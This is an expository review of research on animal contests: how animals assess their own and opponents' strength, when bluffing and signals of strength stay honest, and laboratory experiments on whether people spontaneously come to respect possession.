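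The result is also less secure than it looks. The later study took 72 of its 80 correlations from the 2019 database, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one. Massote and colleagues judged how harmful fights are by whether a species uses weapons, because few studies measure how fighting affects an animal's survival. In the unarmed species, the average correlation for losers was just short of differing significantly from zero, so the contrast between armed and unarmed species may not be sharp. Sampling error does not account for about 87% of the variation among the correlations, and most of this unexplained variation was between individual samples rather than between species.

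An average near zero for winners is also ambiguous. In the example with strengths between 0 and 1, winners have a correlation of 0.5 under self-assessment and −0.5 under mutual assessment. Noisier real measurements would bring both figures closer to zero, but zero would still lie between them. Self-assessment predicts an average of zero only if the analysis already controls for the loser's strength, as some of the original studies may have done. Otherwise, the average could come from a mixture of species that follow different rules, or from fights in which a strong winner shortens the contest by doing more damage.

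### Animals that use both kinds of assessment

An animal may also compare itself with its opponent at one stage of a contest and not at another. Mangrove killifish display before they fight, and the smaller fish is more likely to back down during the display if its opponent is much larger. Once a fight starts, they seem to learn nothing more about each other. A researcher who measured only the fighting would conclude that killifish do not compare themselves with their opponents, although the comparison had already prevented many fights.

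Assessment can also depend on role. A hermit crab that wants another's shell repeatedly raps its own shell against it. Scientific American reports that the attacker seems to learn little or nothing about the defender, while the way the attacker raps influences whether the defender gives up its shell.

Experience might change how an animal decides, but the evidence from pigs is hard to interpret. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, tested 316 pigs in two contests each. Many pairs produced a clear winner without fighting, most often in second contests between unequal pigs. In first contests, and in second contests between pigs that had fought intensively since the first, costs rose with the loser's strength alone.

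In *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) expected pigs that had often play-fought as piglets to judge opponents better. They compared 19 pairs that had played a lot with 19 that had played little. They measured how physically taxing each contest was by combining its length with skin wounds and changes in blood sugar and lactate. The playful pigs fitted the self-assessment model, and the others fitted neither model. Weller and colleagues suggest that play teaches a pig how strong it is. With so few pairs, the lack of a pattern among the less playful pigs may be due to chance.

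Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue that biologists should stop assigning each species to one of two categories. They describe a spectrum from using information only about oneself to using information only about the opponent, with mutual assessment at the midpoint. Members of the same species can fall at different points, and an individual can move along the spectrum as its opponent or surroundings change. If some members of a population compare themselves with opponents and others do not, a correlation across all of them will describe neither group.

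Chapin and colleagues propose detecting such differences by having the same individuals fight repeatedly. However, winning or losing one fight can change how an animal behaves in the next. Elwood also noted that animals make imperfect decisions, which can make it hard to tell which rule an individual is following. In *The point of the triangle and utility of repeated measures* (2019), Chapin and colleagues accept this and suggest first testing whether individuals differ at all. They also acknowledge that the idea still needs evidence from real contests.

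Olof Leimar, who helped develop the sequential assessment game, interprets five decades of research differently. In *Game theory models of animal contests* (2019), he writes that animals often settle conflicts at lower cost because they gain information during contests, and that this is a major reason serious injuries are uncommon. The meta-analyses do not refute him, because they relate strength to contest length and do not count the fights that an early comparison prevented.

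### Both patterns from one mechanism

*Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* (Haluts, Jordan and Gov, 2023) models contests as movement. Two contestants approach a resource that attracts them both. They avoid each other at a distance, are drawn together and fight if they come close enough, and repel each other at very short range. The contest ends when random movement carries them apart or when accumulated losses have weakened the attraction.

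Attraction represents a contestant's willingness to fight, and repulsion represents how intimidating it finds its opponent. In the version with self-assessment, attraction is proportional to the contestant's own strength and repulsion is fixed. In the version with mutual assessment, both depend on the ratio of the two strengths, and a stronger opponent weakens the attraction and increases the repulsion. The average length of a contest grows exponentially with the energy the pair needs to escape each other. A length of 1 is that of a contest between two animals of average strength. If losses during the fight are ignored, the equations and example values that Haluts and colleagues use give these average lengths.

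| Strengths of the two contestants | Self-assessment | Mutual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 7 | 1 |

The same rules of movement therefore produce both patterns that biologists look for. The model does not explain why an animal would use one kind of assessment or the other, because the modeller chooses which strengths affect attraction and repulsion. But researchers could use it to get evidence from how animals move, as well as from how long contests last. Haluts and colleagues recovered the forces between contestants quite accurately from the paths of 30 simulated contests between equals, and researchers could do the same with video of real animals. They could then pair animals of different strengths and see whether an animal's movements depend on its opponent's strength or only on its own.

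In this model, a stronger winner makes a contest longer under self-assessment, because the fight lasts as long as the two are drawn to each other. In the models with fixed limits, the winner's strength has no direct effect on the contest's length.

### The length of wars

*What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) applied Taylor and Elwood's test to wars between states. Many political scientists think of war as a way for each side to learn how strong it is. Two states that both expect to win cannot agree on terms, but battles reveal which is weaker, and that side then has a reason to settle. If the weaker side quits because it has compared its power with its opponent's, wars should be shorter when the winner is more powerful.

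Briffa analysed 44 wars fought between 1823 and 2003, each between two states with a clear winner. He measured power by a combined index of national capability, the number of military personnel, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state with an advantage on any of these was more likely to win. Wars lasted longer when the loser had a higher capability index or a larger military, but also when the winner did. Energy consumption did not fit this pattern, and the results for population were mixed.

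These results count against the idea that losing states give up because they have compared their power with the winner's. They do not fit simple self-assessment either, because the winner's power was at least as closely related to the length of the war as the loser's was. Briffa suggests that losers fight until they can no longer continue, and that winners may prolong a war beyond what victory requires to deter future attacks or force better terms.

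The winner's power may only appear to affect how long a war lasts. Briffa analysed each measure of power separately because some of the winners' and losers' measures were correlated. If powerful winners tended to face powerful losers, their wars would have lasted longer even if only the loser's endurance mattered. Contests with strong winners also last longer among animals that fight to their own limits.

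## When signals of strength can be believed

If animals withdraw from rivals that look stronger, looking strong is as useful as being strong until a fight begins. Contestants that push or wrestle can test each other's strength directly, but many disputes end earlier, after a call, a threat or the sight of a coloured patch. A weak animal could gain a lot by faking these signals.

### When bluffing pays

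In 1976 Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a mutant that looks one size class larger than it is, perhaps because it has a mane, which takes fewer resources to grow than a bigger body. In the model, every other animal is as large as it looks, and the larger animal always wins a fight. Animals attack smaller opponents and give way to larger ones. Against equals they escalate with probability V/C, which is 40% when V = 4 and C = 10.

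The bluff changes two kinds of contest. Opponents of the same size take the bluffer for a larger animal and give way, and slightly larger opponents take it for an equal and attack only some of the time. The bluffer may act on its apparent size, attacking equals and sometimes fighting larger animals, or it may act on its true size and never attack a larger animal. These are a rare bluffer's average payoffs in the model.

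| Contests between true equals | Honest animal | Bluffer acting on apparent size | Bluffer acting on true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 1.84 | 2.43 | 2.64 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 3.02 | 2.70 |

A bluffer that acts on its true size can invade whenever C is greater than V. It never fights, because it attacks only opponents that think it is larger, and they retreat. A bluffer that acts on its apparent size sometimes fights a larger animal and loses. This second kind can always invade if more than a third of contests are between equals. If none are, it can invade only if C is more than about 2.4 (1 + √2) times V, because larger opponents are then wary of attacking an apparent equal.

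Acting on true size is therefore safer, but with these payoffs it does better than bluffing only if fewer than about 32% of contests are between equals. Where equals are common, the bluffer takes the whole prize from each of them, while a contestant that acts on its true size sometimes only displays and then wins half the time.

Once every animal exaggerates its size by the same amount, their relative rankings are the same as before and none gains an advantage. Bluffing is still stable, because an animal that stopped would look smaller than rivals of the same size.

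### Seeing through a bluff

Suppose that some animals bluff more than others, and that a mutant can judge true size while everyone else goes by appearances. The mutant gains when it and its opponent look alike but differ in strength, because it attacks if it is stronger and leaves if it is weaker. It loses when they are equally strong but look different. An opponent that looks larger will attack, and the mutant sometimes fights back when it would have done better to leave. An opponent that looks smaller would retreat if attacked, but the mutant does not always attack it.

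Let p be the frequency of contests in which the two look alike but differ in strength, and p′ the frequency of those in which they look different but are equally strong. By Maynard Smith and Parker's figures, selection favours seeing through the bluff if

p/p′ > C/V − 1

If the two kinds of contest are equally common, C must be less than twice V. If V = 4 and C = 10, the first kind must be more than 1.5 times as common as the second. When fights are dangerous, an animal may do better to respect a bluff even when it could detect it, because its opponent will behave as if the bluff were true.

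Maynard Smith and Parker expected that most populations able to tell bluff from real strength would rely on real strength. But they thought extensive bluffing could persist, especially in species that risk serious injury.

### Roars that depend on body size

Some signals are hard to fake because they depend on the body that produces them. The airway between a stag's larynx and its lips or nostrils strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, in its roar. Larger animals normally have longer airways, which make the formants lower and more closely spaced.

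Red deer stags can exaggerate their size by pulling the larynx down towards the breastbone as they roar, which lengthens the airway. *Roaring High and Low*, a study of the calls of Iberian stags, notes that in Scottish red deer the formant spacing is still a reliable guide to body size when the airway is fully extended. This resembles a population in which everyone bluffs, because if every stag lengthens its airway as far as its body allows, the larger one still sounds larger.

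Stags also respond to this cue, reacting more strongly to recorded roars with lower formants, which indicate a larger rival. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* describes a similar experiment that changed the pitch of the roar instead. Pitch had no clear effect on how soon or how often stags roared back, or on whether they approached. The experiment used too few stags to exclude a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

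Even when a physical limit ties a signal to strength, the match is only approximate, which leaves some room for cheating. *Signaling Aggression* (van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon, 2011) describes a proposal by Hughes that some animals exploit this imprecision. Rivals rely on the general relationship between signal and strength, so an animal whose signal is large for its strength can profit by displaying more often.

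*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) questions whether physical limits explain honesty at all. A limit may stop a stag from sounding larger today, but it does not explain why selection has not removed the limit. The paper suggests that roars may be honest because exaggeration would take resources that a weaker stag needs for other things. Researchers find it hard to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would be worse off if it did.

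### False claims that draw an attack

A patch of colour is easy to produce and need not be physically linked to strength. Early game theorists doubted that such a signal could stay reliable, because if it frightened rivals, every animal would display it and rivals would learn nothing from it.

Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that a signal that takes no effort to make can be honest. In his game, each contestant is either weak or strong and knows its own strength but not its opponent's. Both signal at the same time, choosing either A or B. Honest animals show A if strong and B if weak. They then flee from an opponent that signals greater strength, attack one that signals equal strength, and give one that signals less strength time to leave.

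Suppose that half the animals are strong and the prize is worth 4. A fight between equals lowers each animal's payoff by 1, and an attack by a strong animal lowers a weak one's payoff by 5, even if the weak one tries to flee. The payoffs to a weak animal in an honest population are as follows.

| Signal | Against a strong opponent | Against a weak opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
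| A (bluff) | −5 | 4 | −0.5 |

A weak contestant that bluffs by showing A, the signal of strength, takes the whole prize from weak opponents, but strong ones attack it before it can escape. They do so even without a motive to punish cheats, because a rival that shows A appears to be their equal, and they can win the prize from an equal only by fighting.

Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, gives the condition for honesty in a version of this game. Facing a stronger opponent must cost at least V/2 more than fighting an equal. In the example, the difference is 4 and the threshold is 2, so bluffing fails.

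The amount of cheating depends on how much harm the strong can do. If a strong animal's attack does a weak one only 2.5 units of harm, a rare bluffer averages 0.75 and bluffing spreads. Its advantage shrinks as bluffers meet one another more often. In a population of honest animals and bluffers, the two do equally well when half of the weak animals bluff. If the attack does 2 units of harm or less, all the weak animals bluff and the signal becomes useless.

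Honesty also requires enough strong animals. If only a quarter of the population is strong, a rare bluffer has an average payoff of 1.75, even when an attack lowers its payoff by 5, compared with 0.75 for an honest weak animal.

*Trojan sparrows* (1991) similarly concluded that a population with honest badges (markings that indicate status) can resist cheats if aggressive individuals punish them severely enough.

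### The faces of paper wasps

The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has a yellow face, often with black spots. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported that the spots act as a badge. They scored how broken up each pattern was, using the number of spots and the waviness of their edges. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, queens with more broken patterns tended to be larger and to rank higher in the colony.

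Tibbetts and Dale then painted some wasps' faces to make the pattern more or less broken, and these false patterns made fights worse. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not, so the paint itself was not the cause. In a later American experiment, wasps preferred feeding near dead wasps that researchers had painted with less broken patterns to feeding near those with more broken ones.

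Studies in Europe did not confirm these results. When researchers repeated the feeding experiment in Spain, they found no sign that the wasps judged rivals by their faces. In laboratory colonies of Italian wasps, facial patterns were unrelated to rank or survival.

Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, looked for a benefit in the wild. They followed colonies in southern Spain through the 2008 nesting season and made three comparisons among females that founded nests in groups:

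- They used genetic tests to match offspring to 252 females.
- They inferred the rank of 97 females from the time each spent away from the nest, because lower-ranking wasps do more of the foraging.
- They recorded which of 118 females survived a month of nest founding.

Facial pattern was unrelated to offspring, rank or survival.

Green and colleagues did not test whether wasps attack cheats. But if a pattern carries no information about strength, rivals have no reason to respond to it, which fits the failed feeding experiment. The populations may really differ, since facial patterns vary more in some places than in others. The American evidence is also inconsistent, because the relationship between pattern and body size differed between studies and the relationship with dominance differed between years. The experiment with painted wasps shows that a false signal can provoke aggression in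 some populations, but not that such aggression generally keeps badges honest.

### Signals that cost the weak more

In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are honest because they are wasteful. *Honest Signaling* compares this idea, known as the handicap principle, to displaying wealth by spending it conspicuously. Only an animal with strength to spare can bear the waste. John Maynard Smith and other theorists were sceptical until Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990.

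Grafen modelled males that advertise to females. A male of quality q that advertises at level a survives with probability q^a. One more unit of advertising therefore halves the survival of a male with q = 0.5, but cuts it by only 30% for a male with q = 0.7. To make up for the loss, the extra unit must double the weaker male's reproductive success, but raise the stronger male's by only 43%. The stronger male therefore advertises more, and females can judge quality from the advertisement.

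A stag's roaring rate may work in this way among rivals. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon found in 1979 that it reflects the stag's physical condition. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* explains that rapid roaring takes a lot of energy. A stag in poor condition can exaggerate by roaring faster than it can sustain, but only briefly, and it then has less energy for what comes next. Threat displays also advertise endurance in some lizards and grasshoppers, but van Staaden and colleagues describe the evidence for handicaps as mostly theoretical.

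Számadó and colleagues reject the handicap principle and argue that biologists have misread Grafen's model. In their view, the model shows that weak animals would lose more than they gained by exaggerating, not that honest animals must waste anything. They cite an experiment in which people playing a signalling game signalled honestly whenever the trade-off between costs and benefits depended on their type, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable.

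In contests, a costly signal may indicate weakness. Hurd added a cost to one of the two signals in Enquist's game. Suppose a strong animal loses 0.5 when it fights and beats a weak one. A strong animal that gives the weak signal still wins, but it has to fight weak opponents that would otherwise have fled. Since half of its opponents are weak, it loses 0.25 per contest on average, and it will not accept a higher cost than that to signal strength. A weak animal avoids a loss of 5 when it meets a strong one, so it will accept a cost of up to 0.5 per contest to signal weakness. If the cost is between 0.25 and 0.5, only weak animals use the costly signal.

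Hurd's result applies when both sides signal at once and value the prize equally, as with badges. It does not contradict Grafen's model of courtship, where a stronger male has more, rather than less, to gain by advertising.

In Grafen's model no male gains by exaggerating, because it reduces his chance of survival too much. But an animal likely to die soon anyway has little to lose, like Grafen's desperate intruders. Számadó and colleagues therefore expect such animals to invest more in sexual signals than their condition warrants, and many studies, though not all, support this.

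### Strength and intention

A threat may indicate what an animal will do as well as how strong it is. Early theorists thought that honest signals of intention were even less likely than honest signals of strength, because an animal that threatens to attack can still decide not to, whereas a trait such as a stag's size is fixed during a contest.

Maynard Smith argued in 1974 that selection in a war of attrition should favour displays that look the same however long the animal is prepared to wait. An animal that revealed it would soon give up would encourage its opponent to stay. Any display that indicated persistence would spread to animals that did not mean to persist, and opponents would learn to ignore it. *Communication By Agonistic Displays*, a field study of skuas, found no consistent evidence that opponents could tell from a bird's displays what it would do next, which is consistent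 with this prediction.

In Enquist's model, a signal of intention could be honest because exaggeration is risky. An animal that exaggerates its motivation may persuade a reluctant opponent to leave, but a highly motivated opponent may attack. If that attack would be harmful enough, a poorly motivated animal does better to signal its low motivation honestly.

Leimar and McNamara report good evidence that some displays reveal strength, but say that researchers still disagree about whether displays reveal intention. More motivated birds tend to use stronger threats, as Enquist's argument predicts. But birds often give long sequences of different threats, which the models do not explain, and attacks do not always follow threats in a clear order.

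According to van Staaden and colleagues, much theoretical work predicts a low level of deception in otherwise honest systems, and signals of intention are especially open to it because they take little effort to produce. This deception is difficult to measure because the opponent leaves after a successful bluff, just as it does after an honest threat.

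## Do people invent respect for possession in the laboratory?

No law protects a butterfly's sunspot, so a biologist who sees an intruder leave can look for the reason in the two contestants. People, however, grow up with laws against theft and with parents who make them give back other children's toys. Someone who leaves an unlocked bicycle alone may fear the owner or the police, or may think that taking it is wrong, and an observer cannot tell which. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, point out that almost every legal system protects possession, which leaves researchers without an unprotected population for comparison. In a laboratory, a researcher can give money to one of two strangers and let the other try to take it without being punished.

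Most participants are university students who grew up owning things. The experiments can therefore show how such people settle disputes when nobody enforces a rule, but they are weaker evidence about how the first rules of ownership arose.

### Roles that nobody could see

In theory, people can use arbitrary roles to settle hawk-dove contests. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with 94 students in California. A hawk facing a dove earned 15 points and the dove earned 3. Two doves earned 9 each, and two hawks earned nothing. These payoffs correspond to V = 12 and C = 18, with 3 points added to each. Participants saw the two choices only as A and B. They could switch at any moment during a two-minute round and earned points continuously, so behaviour had time to settle.

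In half of the 20 rounds, each participant played against everyone else in the session at once. In the other half, the computer split the session into two groups, and each participant played only against the members of the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but participants didn't know which one was in use, and the screen looked the same in both.

The split matters because it makes a small difference between the two groups grow. Suppose that 75% of group A and 60% of group B choose hawk. A member of B earns 3.75 as a hawk and 4.5 as a dove, so more of B's members should choose dove. A member of A earns 6 as a hawk and 5.4 as a dove, so more of A's members should choose hawk. In theory, one group ends up all hawks and the other all doves. When everyone plays against everyone, all participants face the same mixture, and the population should stay at two-thirds hawks.

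| At the end of a round | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two groups: predicted | Two groups: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants choosing hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the more and less hawkish group | 21 points (chance) | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Share of the available points earned | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient, where 0 is full equality) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

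The two groups did not separate completely. After two minutes, one or two of the six members of the dovish group still chose hawk, and about one member of the hawkish group chose dove. But in 71 of the 72 rounds that followed another two-group round, one group ended with a share of hawks above two-thirds and the other with a share below it. The group that had been more aggressive in one round tended to be more aggressive in the next as well, even though the computer randomly set everyone's starting choice each round.

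Nobody proposed this arrangement, and the participants could not have described it, since they did not know who belonged to which group. This is good evidence that people can fall into a role convention by trial and error alone. The convention only distantly resembles ownership, because the same people kept winning. Grafen expected consistent losers like the dovish group to fight, but they had little reason to, because a dove still earned 3 points against a group of hawks, while a hawk earned nothing. Some may have resisted anyway. Hawk play rose especially fast at the start of later two-group rounds, and Oprea and colleagues suspect that some players accepted a loss to hinder the other side.

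A real difference between the groups can make a settlement easier. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2026) made one of two groups stronger than the other, and participants then reached an efficient outcome more often. The researchers had expected this because the inequality reduces what the weaker side loses when coordination fails, and because it makes some outcomes fairer than others, which gives people who dislike inequality an obvious choice.

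### Labour, luck and colours

Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti asked whether possession settles disputes better than an arbitrary label, and whether it matters how the possessor got the prize. Their 474 participants, most of them students at an Italian university, played in 79 groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, the computer randomly paired the members of each group, and each pair contested 50 tokens, worth one euro. A hawk facing a dove took all 50. Two hawks lost 25 each. Two doves got 15 each, because sharing cost each of them 10.

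In theory, participants who ignored their roles would choose hawk 58% of the time. With these payoffs, they would average 6.25 tokens a round (Fabbri and colleagues give 7.5). Under either convention, "holder wins" or "holder gives way", they would average 25.

Before each contest, one of five procedures gave the two players different roles:

- **Labour.** Both spent a minute moving sliders on the screen to set positions, and the one who placed more of them correctly received the 50 tokens.
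- **Treasure hunt.** Both searched the same 25 squares for a hidden code, and the first to find and register it received the tokens.
- **Gift.** The computer gave the tokens to one of them at random.
- **Earned colour.** Both took part in the treasure hunt, but the winner received only a colour, red or blue, and neither player held the tokens.
- **Random colour.** The computer assigned the colours by chance.

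The instructions never used words such as "owner" or "possession". After each round, participants saw how often their group had chosen hawk and how much players in each role had earned on average.

Fabbri and colleagues compared the five versions by regression. The table shows their estimates converted to odds relative to labour, so 0.5 means the odds were half those after labour. "Holder" here includes the player with the earned colour. For random colours, which favour neither player, it means the player whose colour had won more often in the group's first ten rounds.

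| How the roles arose | Holder chooses hawk | Opponent chooses hawk | More pairs in which the holder wins | More pairs in which the opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Treasure hunt | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Earned colour | 0.73* | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Gift | 0.61* | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Random colour | 0.58* | 1.62* | 0.53* | 5.50* |

(An asterisk marks a difference from labour that is significant at the 5% level.)

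Whenever one player possessed the tokens, behaviour moved towards the rule that the possessor wins, and never towards the paradoxical rule. In the hawk-dove model both rules are equally stable, so it predicts that about half the groups would adopt each. Random colours produced a clear convention in only one of 15 groups. Without a convention, each colour wins about as often as the other, so the high figure in the last column does not mean that these groups adopted an opposite rule.

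Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession is a better cue than a label, but their figures suggest that merit accounted for much of the coordination. Winning the treasure hunt led to nearly the same amount of coordination whether the winner received the tokens or only a colour (0.87 and 0.89). Tokens received as a gift led to less coordination than an earned colour. The effect of possession is clearest when chance assigned the roles, since players who were given tokens won more consistently than players who were given only a colour.

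There are other ways to explain the effect of merit. Someone who has just lost a contest may be more cautious in the next one, as animals often are. Participants may also have given way because they expected a player who had worked for the tokens to be more determined to keep them, whether or not they thought the player deserved them. The estimates partly fit this explanation, because how holders had acquired the tokens affected their own aggression more than their opponents' restraint.

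The working paper that preceded the article, also called *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2019), instead reports that the groups without merit or possession settled on a "bullying" outcome with very unequal earnings, and that possession prevented this inequality. Possession can have that effect only if it changes hands. In the gift version, each player held the tokens in about half of the rounds, so a rule that favoured holders favoured everybody in turn. If one player had received the gift every time, the rule would have given that player everything.

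### First come, first served

Other experiments let participants move around a virtual world, where they had to discover what there was to dispute. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) gave the ten participants in each session avatars that could search for food and fight over it, and paid them cash for the food they collected. The food lay in clusters in one condition and was spread evenly in the other.

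The avatar that had arrived first was more likely to win a dispute where food was clustered, but had no such advantage where food was spread evenly and damaging fights were rare. DeScioli and Wilson see this as a convention that people apply when fighting becomes a problem. When food was spread evenly, an avatar that met a rival could feed elsewhere, so it had little need for a rule. But winning more often does not by itself show that latecomers deferred to a rule, because arriving first may bring some practical advantage in a fight, as with animals in burrows.

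### Rules for catching whales

Whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries hunted beyond the reach of any state, yet had clear rules about who owned a whale. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that these rules fit the behavior of the whales being hunted. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and seldom dive. A whale belonged to the boat whose line held it, and if it broke free, anyone could take it. American crews hunted sperm whales, which could drag an attached boat under water. Under their rule, the first boat to harpoon a whale owned it for as long as the crew kept up the chase, even with no line attached.

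Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, built a computer game to see whether people who knew nothing of this history would arrive at similar rules. The 144 students played in 24 groups of six. Each player steered a stick figure around an area where circles drifted, and could throw a line at any circle within range. Each circle was worth a dollar. A line cost 10 cents, took five seconds to pull in a circle, and sometimes failed. A 20-cent line marked the circle with the player's colour, so the player could claim it if it escaped.

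Any player could also throw a line at a circle that somebody else was pulling in. If both succeeded, each got 25 cents and the remaining 50 cents was lost. The participants played in pairs for 13 rounds and then in their group of six for another 13. They could talk in a chat room after every hunt.

Six of the groups hunted slow, easily caught circles modeled on right whales, and six hunted fast ones that usually escaped the first line. Wilson and colleagues measured disorder by counting the lines players threw at a circle already on someone else's line.

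| Groups | Number of groups | Lines thrown at another player's catch, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Slow prey, orderly | 3 | 1.8 |
| Slow prey, disorderly | 3 | 8.0 |
| Fast prey (adjusted for the extra lines it takes) | 6 | 4.3 |
| Slow prey, sorted as "civil" | 6 | 1.6 |
| Slow prey, sorted as "rude" | 6 | 4.9 |

Under the same conditions, three groups of strangers established order and three had a free-for-all. The prey did not determine the rule in the way Ellickson's account predicts. All six groups with fast prey used more lines that fitted the British rule than the American one.

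Ellickson's whalers had chosen their trade and depended on their reputation in it, whereas the students had to play with whoever turned up. Wilson and colleagues therefore ran six more sessions with 12 people in each. After the first 13 rounds, they put the three pairs that had interfered least with each other's catches into a "civil" group and the other three pairs into a "rude" one, without telling anyone. The civil groups then interfered about a third as often as the rude ones, and in five of the six civil groups more than 80% of the other lines followed the British rule. The comparison with the rude groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.066, one-sided).

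Wilson and colleagues conclude that a rule of property needs civil-minded people as well as suitable prey. However, they sorted people by how often they had interfered in pairs, then measured how often they interfered in larger groups. The result shows that the behaviour persists when pairs merge, but not whether it comes from a lasting disposition or from what each pair had happened to learn together. One rude group also interfered less over time, going from 12 lines thrown at other players' catches in its first round to one in each of its last two with slow prey.

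In the last phase, the slow prey became fast without warning. The six civil groups stayed orderly at first, but interference then rose on average, and clearly in three of them. Some players seemed to realize that something had changed, and one asked the others to "just keep to the old rules". No group had clearly adopted the American rule after 13 rounds. A convention that suits one set of conditions can therefore fail in another before people find a replacement.

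The hawk-dove model does not easily explain the orderly groups. A latecomer who also succeeds gets 25 cents for a 10-cent line, while the first player's share falls from a dollar to 25 cents. If no free circle is near, interfering is profitable even when both players succeed. An intruder therefore gains from a fight, and under that condition the model's ownership convention is not stable. Wilson and colleagues accept that unruly outsiders could invade a group that follows either whaling rule. The players held back although it cost them money in the short run, perhaps because they expected the others to do the same, as in Hume's account of property.

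### What children expect

If respect for possession does not depend on law, it should appear in children too young to know about courts. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti cite several studies in which young children fought hard to keep objects they possessed and also recognised other people's possession of objects. They think these results suggest that the disposition is innate, though they accept that their own experiment cannot separate nature from nurture.

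The studies of children do not completely separate learned respect for possession from innate respect either. Toddlers know nothing of property law, but by the age of two or three they have heard adults say "that's hers" and "give it back" many times. A rule learned at home would produce much the same behavior as an innate one.

Psychologists told six- to eight-year-olds short stories about two characters in conflict and asked which would probably win. The stories varied which character owned the disputed item, who was hungrier, who was bigger or stronger, and who had stronger allies. The children's answers followed the logic of the asymmetric war of attrition, even when the cues conflicted, for example when one character was stronger and the other had more at stake.

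When the children judged how hard a character would search for something, rather than who would win it, their answers followed a different pattern, so they were not just favouring one type of character in every situation. The psychologists had chosen young children because adults in modern Western societies learn that strength should not settle disputes. Ownership was one of several cues in the stories, and the results do not show why it affected the children's answers. A child may expect the owner to win because that is the rule, or because an owner usually cares more about the thing.

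### How spontaneous is the respect?

Economists who follow Hume and Sugden call such rules spontaneous, meaning that people arrive at them without anyone planning or imposing them. The experiments support this in one sense, because nobody told the participants to respect possession and no authority punished those who did not. The evidence is much weaker that the rule was spontaneous in the sense that participants invented it during the experiment.

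In all three of the orderly groups in the first experiment, one of the whalers openly proposed the British rule in the chat soon after the pairs had merged. One player wrote "First tagged first served" and asked for "no pirates". A player in another group warned that "if you steal another person's hit we all lose 50". The game did not define stealing. The players brought that idea with them, and had only to agree that a line on a circle counted as possession. Their agreements began with open proposals, rather than arising gradually and without promises as Hume supposed.

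The failure of random colours supports the same conclusion. If participants were inventing a convention, red and blue would have served as well as possession, because both players could see them and the payoffs were identical. Yet hardly any group learned to use them in 30 rounds. The participants in California did develop roles with no meaning, but they could revise their choices continuously for two minutes at a time and usually had the previous round to build on. Random colours might also have worked eventually, but possession worked within a short session, as we would expect if participants had followed that rule all their lives.

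Respect for possession is also far from universal in the laboratory. In half of the first six groups with slow prey, participants did not respect each other's catches. In an earlier experiment, published in 2010, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson gave each of eight participants a virtual plot that produced two kinds of goods, and left out the protection against theft that a previous version of the software had provided. Wilson and colleagues describe the result as rampant disorder.

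Institutions outside the laboratory affect what people do inside it. In a taking game, one person decides how much of another's money to take, and the other can do nothing about it. Fabbri et al. (2024) ran one in Benin about ten years after a reform had introduced formal property rights in randomly selected villages. In 2017, two members of the team had found in other Beninese villages that the reform reduced how much people took from members of their own village. Because the villages were chosen at random, this reduction is good evidence that law can increase respect for possession even in situations the law does not cover.

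The taking game also shows a limit of the hawk-dove explanation. In that model, an intruder gives way because the owner might fight. In the taking game the owner cannot fight, so a person who cared only about money would take everything, but people usually leave something. They even keep less than in the more familiar version, where they start with the money and decide how much to give away. Fear of resistance cannot explain this restraint, although a habit formed where owners do resist might.

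### Property as a sense of what is right

Bart Wilson, an economist who took part in several of these experiments, argues that people start with a shared sense of right and wrong and turn it into rules when someone offends against it. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, takes as a motto a line from the Roman jurist Julius Paulus, that "the rule arises from our knowledge of what is right". He thinks the conventional account has the order wrong, because it holds that people first fall into a pattern that saves them from fighting and may later come to regard it as right.

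Wilson compares the rules of property to those of polite conversation. Few people could list the rules of conversation, but everyone notices when a bore breaks one, and somebody thinks of saying "do not bore" only after that happens. Similarly, people who share a practice of leaving each other's things alone do not need to state a rule until somebody takes something. They then disagree about whether that act was wrong, and they formulate a rule by drawing on everything they already understand about such cases. For Wilson, the immediate purpose of property is to protect people from losing things wrongfully. The benefits that economists stress, such as being able to use a thing in peace, come after that.

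*Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) quotes a conversation that illustrates the moral language players used in an experiment where they made and traded digital goods. One player suggested doing things the "right way", with each making one colour of good and both sharing the results. The other replied that they had been doing this until the first player "started stealing". Both appealed to a standard that was not in the software, and the second player was complaining of being wronged, not just reporting that the payoffs had changed.

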